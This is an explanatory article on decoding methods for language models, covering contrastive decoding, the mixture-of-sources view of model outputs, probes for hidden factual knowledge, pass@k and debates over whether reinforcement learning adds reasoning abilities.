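# Contrastive decoding, layer contrast and classifier-free guidance: steering language models toward their better outputs

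## What does ordinary sampling from a language model miss?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To generate text, it needs a decoding method, which is a rule for choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Contrastive decoding, layer contrast and classifier-free guidance are families of decoding methods that leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the scores of the candidate pieces just before the choice. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Li, Holtzman and colleagues run a strong model and a weak one on the same text and favour the pieces to which the strong model gives much more probability than the weak one does. Layer contrast uses a single model and replaces the weak model's prediction with one from an earlier layer. Classifier-free guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt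 (the user's text) and exaggerates the difference.

All of these methods are motivated by the mixed quality of training data. A language model learns to predict everything from encyclopedia articles to forum posts by people who half remember a fact, so its output is a blend of good and bad. If a decoding rule could favour the better part of that blend, the same model would give better answers without further training.

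### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; the models of Li and colleagues split "unicorn" in two. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and pretend that only three tokens exist, with logits of 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Softmax makes that 67%, 24% and 9%. (These are made-up numbers, though the mistake is a popular one.)

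Ordinary sampling draws a token at random in those proportions, so it yields Canberra about one time in four. Temperature, t for short, changes the proportions by dividing every logit before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(logit_i / t) / Σ_j exp(logit_j / t)

At t = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At t = 0.5 Sydney's probability rises to 87% and Canberra's falls to 12%. As t approaches zero, temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, in this case Sydney.

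Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one and retains those with the highest total probability. With two beams, "Sydney" and "Canberra" both survive the first step, and the probabilities of later words determine which is chosen. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, and samples from that set. Setting p = 0.9 removes Melbourne and leaves Sydney and Canberra at 73% and 27%.

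Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling because plain sampling drifts into nonsense. In any given context, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary hardly fit. Each has a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up. If such tokens hold 2% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has less than a 2% chance of containing none of them. A single absurd word then becomes context for everything after it.

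Low temperature and greedy decoding sharpen the distribution, making likely outputs even more likely. In the Australian example, sharpening makes the wrong answer more likely because that answer already has the highest probability. Whether this is typical depends on where the probabilities come from.

### A blend of sources

One way to think about it is to write the model's output as a sum over kinds of source:

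P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) × P(continuation | k, prompt)

Here k indexes the mixture components, which are the kinds of source (careful expert, careless poster) whose text the model has learned to continue. The weight P(k | prompt) is large when sources of kind k are common in the training data and tend to produce text like the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula, with an integral over "latent concepts" in place of the sum, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

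Canberra's 24% probability depends on how much weight the model gives to careful and careless sources. If careful sources have a weight of 0.2 and put 90% on Canberra, while careless ones have a weight of 0.8 and put 8% on it, the total is 0.18 + 0.064, or about 24%. If the same sentence appears in a geography textbook and the careful sources' weight rises to 0.8, Canberra's probability rises to about 74%, even though the model has learned nothing new. Lowering the temperature on the original prompt could not have produced this increase, because it only favors the token that is already most likely.

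The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of sorting a corpus by source. One can dispute whether trained networks work something like this, with internal states that represent the likely author and steer the continuation accordingly.

When researchers build the training data as a mixture, networks behave this way. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, generated a toy encyclopedia from three types of author in equal numbers: one believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both, contradictions included. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels. Its samples fell into the three types in nearly equal shares, and a linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the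 average state for A-type articles made the network produce A-type propositions 89% of the time. Xie and colleagues prove that the right component comes to dominate the sum as examples accumulate in a prompt. Their proof assumes synthetic data from a mixture of simple statistical processes, components distinct enough to tell apart, and a model that fits the data perfectly.

There is less evidence from real text. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that neuron's value controlled the sentiment of the generated reviews. But he also says that real models do not infer authors as cleanly as his toy model does, because if they did, they would contradict themselves less often within a document.

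The main experiment on truthfulness is by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a chat model, Alpaca, on true answers to some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and then asked it other questions from the test about unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not produce a similar gain. They suggest that truthful sources share recognisable features, and that fine-tuning moved the model toward that whole group of sources. The result is suggestive, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model can learn to give that answer without learning anything about sources. On a second set of misconceptions, the gain was only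 five percentage points, from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

More recently, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the picture to commercial assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite internal features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human characters and produce the same trait in the Assistant when researchers inject them. They warn that interpretability tools may simply be better at finding features that survive from pretraining, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account. Anthropic's short summary of the *persona selection model* is also cautious. The company is confident that personas are an important part of assistant behaviour, but less confident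 that they explain it completely or will remain a good explanation under heavier post-training. If the account is roughly right, post-training has already done some of the reweighting that a decoding method would attempt, so the method has less room to improve a finished assistant than a raw pretrained model.

The mixture view is well supported for small networks trained on data that really are mixtures. For large models it is still partly an analogy, because nobody has a list of the components in a commercial model or a way to measure how much weight each one gets for a given prompt.

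Suppose a language model does blend many experts. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that sampling from an equal mixture of experts never does better on average than the best expert, because the mixture's average quality is just the average of the experts' qualities. Low-temperature sampling is not bound by this limit. It returns the answer to which the experts jointly give the most probability, which is in effect a majority vote and can cancel mistakes that each expert makes alone.

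Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on the move records of online chess games between players rated below a cap. With caps of 1000 and 1300, the models played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. With a cap of 1500, the model did not surpass the players in its data. Their explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Stronger players' errors would then be less scattered, so a vote would remove fewer of them. Moves in the data do vary less as the cap rises, which is consistent with this explanation, although the researchers could measure the variation only in positions that occur often.

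Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the exercise with fictional facts. When a hundred simulated experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, a model fine-tuned on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. The improvement depends on the errors being independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer is wrong, as with Sydney. It can still help if experts write more about what they know. The weights in the sum then depend on the question, and the model can outperform every single source by relying on the right one for each topic. The setting is synthetic throughout, but it separates two easily confused remedies, sharpening the blend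 and changing its weights.

### Two meanings of "mode"

In discussions of decoding, a model's "mode" can mean either a mixture component or the single most likely string. A mixture component, such as the voice of a careful encyclopedist, can produce any number of different texts. Steering a model toward a better component is a sensible aim, but searching for the single most likely string often produces useless text.

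The clearest demonstration comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable output and ran it on a standard English-German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) contains an example in which the empty output ranks first and the best translation tenth.

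This happens partly because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every additional token lowers it. A translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 0.0008. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation is more probable. The model still puts 99.9% of its probability on non-empty translations, but that probability is spread over a huge number of acceptable wordings. A perfect model would give the empty translation zero probability, so modelling error also contributes, but a tiny error is enough.

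Holtzman and colleagues found another source of repetition in GPT-2, a 2019 model. The probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, so a loop becomes more likely to continue the longer it runs. Beam search with 32 beams repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and with 64 or more beams it stopped immediately. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of short word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. These models are all older and smaller than those in use today, but greedy decoding remains common, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods.

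### Three ways to miss a correct answer

In the simplest case, the correct token has a decent probability but another token has more. In the opening example of Li and colleagues, the correct continuation is "1961", to which the large model gives a probability of 0.1. Much of the rest goes to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already mentioned, so greedy decoding repeats the place names. Ten random samples would include "1961" about two times in three, but nothing in the samples would show that it is the right one. A method that rescales next-token scores could help here, since it only has to reorder candidates that are already near the top.

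Greedy search can also miss a correct answer because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it may overlook probable words that come only after an improbable one. Suppose an answer can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "Since" (0.4). "The" has ten possible continuations, each with a probability of 0.1, while "Since" has one with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The", even though the best answer beginning with "The" has a total probability of 0.06 and the one beginning with "Since" has 0.36. The useful signal here is the probability of the whole answer. Adjusting the first token's score doesn't take that into account, so it helps only if it happens to push the right way. Whole-answer probability can be a fair guide among answers of similar length, but it is a terrible one for choosing between an answer and nothing, which is why it led to the empty translations.

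The hardest case for sampling is an answer that the model encodes internally but almost never outputs. Another experiment by Joshi and colleagues comes closest to a controlled demonstration. They trained a small network on equations from simulated agents, some mostly truthful and some mostly not. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's state just before it answers. On an operator the probes had not seen, they recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, far above control probes for an unrelated operation. Accuracy was similar whether or not the equation came from a truthful agent. The network apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent.

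But that network did print each kind of answer for some agent, so its true answers were missing only from its responses to certain prompts. A stronger case would be a large model that encodes a fact but hardly ever states it, however often one samples. To find one, a researcher has to compare the model's internal states with many of its answers to the same question.

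## How much does a model know that its samples do not show?

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this comparison for the instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions, and a separate, larger model marked the answers right or wrong. The questions come from the Wikidata database and ask who someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents an artist. The researchers chose these four types because each question has a single correct answer that is hard to guess. (Capital cities would have been too easy, since there are only about 200 of them.)

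### Ranking answers instead of producing them

One answer is a poor guide to what a model encodes, because greedy decoding can miss a likely answer and a wrong model can guess right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank. They pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one, score both, and count how often the correct one wins:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

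A K of 1 means that every correct wording outranks every wrong answer, which they call full knowledge.

K depends on the method used to score the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect" when given the question and a proposed answer. Internal scores can also use the network's hidden states. The researchers used a linear probe, which reads the hidden state after the model has processed a question and an answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

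One real example comes from Gemma, which was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
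| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Across all the questions, the probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This gap is relative, like the one between a K of 0.5 and a K of 0.7, and does not mean that the models could answer 40% more questions. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma and was statistically significant for every model on every type of question.

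P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it is why Llama's gap is so small. Asking a model to check a proposed answer can therefore recover some of what is missing from its samples, but decoding methods that adjust next-token scores don't include this step.

### Answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, this fell to 7.2%. The true probability is probably even lower, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time.

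The practical gains were smaller than the 40% gap suggests. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the correct answer was added by hand wherever the samples lacked it, but this can't be done in practice because it requires knowing the answer. Picking a correct answer every time the original samples contained one would have given 44.3%, so for many questions the probe missed a correct answer that had been sampled. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct answers were guesses.

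### What the probe may be reading

The probe had an advantage over the external scores because the researchers trained it on 2,000 labelled questions and did not train the external scores. If the probe learned facts during that training, K partly measures the probe. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one asked about in one set was an answer in the other. The probe worked nearly as well with half as much training data. It seems unlikely that a linear classifier could learn who wrote unrelated books from so few examples.

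A probe trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions might learn to detect whether a question is familiar to the model rather than whether an answer is correct, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They present this as a precaution and did not test whether a simpler design would have failed.

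The probe may have taken a shortcut by learning to favour tidy database names. The correct answers in its training set all matched the database's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces odder text. The answers that the researchers added by hand were also tidy database names. Many of the wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are tidy names too, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Adding wrong names from the same database would be a good check. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives the concern some support, finding that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its internal signals of truth tend to come from patterns in the answer itself.

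*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that internal signals mainly track whether the model is recalling associations with the subject, so a false answer based on a strong association looks much like a true one. The Volvo question is an example. The probe ranked the answers correctly, but its scores for "Volvo" and "BMW Group" were close, at 0.080 and 0.065.

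*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's hidden states do. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Much of the information such probes use is therefore also present in other models' hidden states. This is a reason not to treat a successful probe as a direct reading of one model's knowledge, but it does not refute Gekhman and colleagues, because a fact that two models encode is still encoded in both.

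*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests what a model knows without using hidden states. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in training, then tests whether the model can also answer direct questions about it. The paper concludes that recall is the main bottleneck. One weakness of the test is that the preceding text may let a model infer a fact it never stored. Still, the result fits the mixture account, as does the example of the geography textbook that made Canberra more likely.

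I think this evidence shows that small models encode some obscure facts that their output probabilities rank badly. The size of the gap is much less certain, and Gekhman and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above 9 billion parameters.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Repeated sampling needs no probe. One draws k answers and counts a problem as solved if any of them is correct, and pass@k is the share of problems solved in this way. If each sample has an independent probability p of being correct, then for a single problem:

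pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chances of solving three problems in one attempt are 0.5, 0.02 and 0, its pass@1 is the average, about 17%. With 100 samples, it almost certainly solves the first problem, has an 87% chance of solving the second and has no chance of solving the third, so its pass@100 is about 62%. To estimate pass@k from real data, researchers usually draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k samples picked from the n include a correct one.

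In mathematics, accuracy rises steeply with the number of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this rise for 7-billion-parameter base models (models without post-training). The table also shows results for the same models after reinforcement learning with GRPO, a widely used algorithm.

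| Test and source | Base, 1 sample | Base, 256 samples | After GRPO, 1 sample | After GRPO, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| MATH500 (Yue and colleagues) | 34.5% | 96.2% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| MATH500 (Chen and colleagues) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 (Chen and colleagues) | 7.4% | 53.3% | 10.8% | 46.7% |

One can read the *Inside-Out* results in the same way. A random sample was correct 13.3% of the time, and at least one of about 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3% of questions. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but a smaller gain for facts than for mathematics makes sense. A model cannot work out who married an obscure painter, but a mathematical problem often has several routes to the answer, and a model that makes a mistake on one attempt may avoid it on the next.

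A high pass@k shows that a model can produce correct answers when sampled repeatedly, but not that it can tell which answers are correct. In these experiments, a checker with the answer key identified them. Part of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k also comes from formatting errors at k = 1 rather than faulty reasoning. Base models often format their responses badly, and scores rose on every test when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response.

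*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that lucky guesses also inflate pass@k when k is large, especially if the answers are short numbers. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. For problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, they read the solutions by hand, looking for at least one valid chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found one for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME 2024, after removing questions that the model could guess without reasoning, they found one for five of six, not counting an ambiguous case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. These checks cover few problems, but they suggest that luck does not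 explain most of the gain.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the last two columns of the table. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. GRPO raised accuracy on the first attempt in every row, while accuracy over 256 attempts changed little or fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones.

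On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. As training continued from step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, but pass@256 fell from 66% to 64%. By contrast, imitating a stronger model's written solutions raised accuracy at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve.

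Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why this might happen. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems, where every solution fails. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across their five models. When they first trained the models on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty hard problems per round, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. This shows that the limit can move, but because the teacher supplied the new solutions, the result also fits Yue and colleagues' distinction between reinforcement and imitation.

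Chen and colleagues dispute the inference from a falling pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so further training on it cannot raise the figure and may narrow the range of solutions. Such losses can hide gains on other problems. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Their method, which concentrates on such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

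But 256 failures do not prove that the model cannot produce a solution. If its success rate on a problem were 0.2%, it would still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues include an analysis of sampling noise, but no finite number of failed samples can distinguish a very rare solution from an impossible one.

Artificial tasks allow more control. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) used mazes that a vision-language model never solved in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, its success rate on two-turn mazes rose to about 10%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions f and g separately, without seeing the combination f(g(x)), and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave a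 model with the component skills solutions that extra sampling did not match. When a model had instead memorised the combined task, drawing 32 samples from it before reinforcement learning was enough to match its performance afterwards.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. If a solution needs ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the model solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, it solves the problem in 35% of attempts. The model can now solve a problem that looked unsolvable, yet it has only become more reliable at things it could already do. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call this a new ability or a more likely old one.

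Researchers still disagree about what long training does. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of solvable problems and prolonged training can widen it, whereas Yue and colleagues saw only narrowing in their 450 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning as well as correct final answers, and that pass@k misses the improvement in reasoning because it checks only the answers.

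The evidence seems strong that much of the first-attempt gain in these small models comes from solutions they could produce before training. If so, a better decoding method might obtain some of that gain without training. Power sampling tries to do this by favouring whole answers to which the model assigns high probability.

### What a decoding rule can reach

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often a base model solves them in one attempt. Problems solved 10% to 60% of the time are "reachable". Those with lower success rates, down to about 0.2%, have rare but recoverable solutions. At that lower limit, 256 samples have a 40% chance of including a correct one. Problems with even lower success rates count as out of reach. The reachable problems are the most promising for a method that reweights tokens.

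Canberra, at 24% in the earlier example, would count as reachable because it trails Sydney by only one logit, so a small correction would put it ahead. "Volvo", at 1.2%, trails "BMW" by more than four logits, which is a confident error from a model that had already been post-trained.

Contrastive decoding has another obstacle for rare answers, a plausibility mask that discards every token whose probability is below a fraction alpha of the top token's. With alpha at 0.1, Canberra is well above its cut-off of 6.7%. If the first token of "Volvo" is about as unlikely as the whole answer, it is far below its cut-off of roughly 7.6%, and the mask removes it before any reweighting can raise its probability.

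The mask is less likely to rule out a long solution than an equally improbable short factual answer, because the long solution's low probability is spread over more tokens. Ten choices at 50% each give a solution a total probability of only 0.1%, but none of its tokens comes near the cut-off, and a small increase in probability at each step could make the whole solution much likelier. If a two-token name has a total probability below 0.3%, however, at least one of its tokens is below 5.5%, and the mask removes that token whenever the leading one is above 55%. Lowering alpha would keep the name, but also many other unlikely tokens that the mask is meant to exclude.

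## Why should subtracting a weaker prediction improve a stronger one?

Contrastive decoding scores each candidate token with two predictions, a strong one (the expert) and a weak one (the amateur). Li and colleagues took both from ordinary language models of the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which have 13 billion and 125 million parameters. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine the two logits of a token like this:

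score = (1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

Beta (β) is the contrast strength, and at β = 0 the amateur has no influence. The score also equals the expert logit plus β times the difference between the expert and amateur logits, so the rule starts at the expert's prediction and moves further in the direction from the amateur to the expert. Suppose one token's logit is 3 in the amateur and 4 in the expert, while another's is 5 in the amateur and 4.5 in the expert. The expert alone ranks the second token higher. With β = 0.5 the scores are 4.5 and 4.25, so the first token now ranks higher because its logit rises from the amateur to the expert.

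The rule has an equivalent form in probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so raising e to the power of the score gives:

P(token) ∝ p_e × (p_e / p_a)^β

Here p_e and p_a are the token's probabilities under the expert and the amateur, and ∝ means that the values must still be divided by their total. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes the original method of Li and colleagues, which ranks tokens by the ratio p_e / p_a alone.

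Wang and colleagues define the whole family of methods by this weighted difference. The methods differ mainly in what they subtract, which can be a smaller model's prediction, or the same model's prediction when given a reversed instruction or a distorted copy of an image.

The contrast changes the expert's top token only if the amateur gives that token a much larger lead than the expert does. If the expert's logit for B is higher than its logit for A, A overtakes B only when B's lead in the amateur is more than (1 + β)/β times its lead in the expert. At β = 0.5 the factor is three. In the Australian example, Sydney leads Canberra by one logit in the expert, so greedy decoding switches to Canberra only if Sydney leads by more than three logits in the amateur, a probability ratio of about 20 to 1.

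An amateur that gives every token the same probability doesn't change the expert's ranking of tokens. Dividing by a constant leaves p_e^(1 + β), which, once normalized, is the expert's distribution at a temperature of 1/(1 + β). Sharpening is therefore a special case of contrast, and any other effect of contrast must come from differences among the amateur's token probabilities.

### The plausibility mask

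On its own, the ratio p_e / p_a is a poor guide to the next token. In the opening example of Li and colleagues, where the right continuation is "1961", the token with the highest ratio in the vocabulary is "NetMessage". The expert gives it a probability of 3 in a billion and the amateur 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but the expert's is almost 40,000 times the amateur's.

The opposite failure happens when a token is too easy to predict. After "unic", both models give "orn", which completes "unicorn", a probability of about 0.99. The ratio of the two probabilities is barely above 1, so a bad continuation can outrank "orn" merely because the amateur gives it an even lower probability than the expert does.

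The plausibility mask handles both cases by keeping only the tokens that pass this test:

p_e(token) ≥ α × (probability of the expert's top token)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token survives if its logit is within 2.3 of the highest. "NetMessage" falls far short of that. After "unic", the cut-off is 9.9% and all the alternatives together have about 1%, so only "orn" survives. Whenever the expert gives one token more than 1/(1 + α) of the probability, or 91%, every other token is removed and the amateur cannot affect the result.

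Without the mask, the MAUVE score of Li and colleagues' method fell from 0.92 to 0.01 with a GPT-2 expert. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell this far because the method ranks tokens by the pure ratio. With β = 0.5 instead, the contrast would multiply the probability of "NetMessage" by about 200 before renormalising, which would still leave it below one in a million. O'Brien and Lewis found that the exact value of α mattered little as long as β stayed below 1.

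They also tested whether the mask alone could explain the gain. They set α = 0.1 and β = 0, so that the mask removed unlikely tokens and the amateur played no part, and single samples improved. But when they sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the full method helped and the mask alone did not. Removing unlikely tokens evidently explains only part of the gain.

### Logits and a shared vocabulary

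The rule requires a logit from both predictions for every token that survives the mask, so it can't be used with a service that returns only finished text. If the predictions come from two models, both must also split text into tokens in the same way. If one model has "Canberra" as a single token and the other builds it from "Can" and "berra", the second model has no logit for the whole word. Models in the same family often share a vocabulary, which is a practical reason to take the amateur from the expert's family. A small amateur adds little computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur adds about 2% to the computation per token of a 65-billion-parameter expert.

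Several methods can combine models that have different vocabularies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each model's predictions from tokens into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the probability of the next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the valid token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte. Predictions from models with different tokens can then be combined, although generation is slower. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) proposes a compromise that takes less computation, translating each model's predictions into the largest vocabulary the models have in common. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) lets each model keep its own tokens and only requires that they spell the same text.

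Hayase and colleagues used their conversion to test proxy-tuning, a close relative of the contrast rule. Proxy-tuning subtracts the logits of a small untuned model from those of its instruction-tuned version, then adds the difference to the logits of a large untuned model. On the word problems of GSM8K, untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3%, the tuned small model 51.9%, and the combination 76.6%. A difference between logits can therefore transfer something useful from one model to another. In this case, the useful part came from the small model's extra training. Ordinary contrastive decoding involves no such training, so it is less obvious what its difference contains.

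### Reweighting a mixture of sources

One possibility is that the expert and the amateur have learned from the same sources but give them different weights. The expert, as the larger model, may be better at recognizing from the prompt that the writer is careful, and so give more weight to careful sources. Subtracting the amateur would then exaggerate that shift.

In this made-up example, a question has a true answer A, a popular misconception B and a junk continuation C. The expert gives the careful source a weight of 0.3, and the amateur gives it 0.1.

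| Answer | Careful source | Careless source | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 60% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 1.67 |
| B (misconception) | 39.5% | 89.99% | 74.8% | 84.9% | 0.88 |
| C (junk) | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.06% | 2.66 |

Choosing by the ratio alone selects C. The careful source rarely produces C, but it does so 50 times as often as the careless source, compared with six times as often for A. The ratio measures how distinctive a token is of the careful source, rather than how likely that source is to use it. With α at 0.1, the mask's cut-off is 7.5%, which excludes C and leaves A with the highest ratio.

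A weaker contrast has much less effect. At β = 0.5, O'Brien and Lewis's usual setting, A rises from 25% to about 31%, and greedy decoding still picks B. A becomes more likely than B only when β exceeds about 1.7. At about 2.4, the odds of A against B match those of the careful source, and a stronger contrast makes the output more confident than the source it is supposed to imitate.

Sharpening the expert's distribution by raising its probabilities to the fourth power changes A's probability in the wrong direction, cutting it to about 1%. The contrast rule does the same at β = 3 if the amateur gives every token the same probability. With the table's amateur and the mask, β = 3 instead raises A to 69%. Sharpening favours the majority component, whereas contrast can favour a minority one, provided the expert gives it more weight than the amateur does.

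If the amateur instead gave the careful source a weight of 0.5, more than the expert's 0.3, the same rule at β = 0.5 would push A down from 25% to about 21%. The formula exaggerates the difference between the expert and the amateur without identifying which source is careful, so the method depends on that difference pointing toward better text.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that subtraction often helps. They scored three kinds of Wikipedia-style text: real passages, samples from the model, and the repetitive loops that greedy decoding tends to produce. The expert alone gave the loops a much higher average log-probability, −0.79 per token compared with −3.20 for the real passages. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities reversed the order. Tokens in the real passages were on average about 1.9 times as likely under the expert as under the amateur, compared with 1.2 times for the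 loops. This supports the idea that small models are especially prone to repetition and that subtraction counteracts it. But the figure for the model's own samples was 1.8, close to that for the real passages. The test shows that the contrast can distinguish ordinary text from repetitive loops, but not that it can distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

If a token's logit rises between a small model and a large one, it might rise further in an even larger model. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that the contrast rule reproduces the predictions of a larger, hypothetical model if every token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size.

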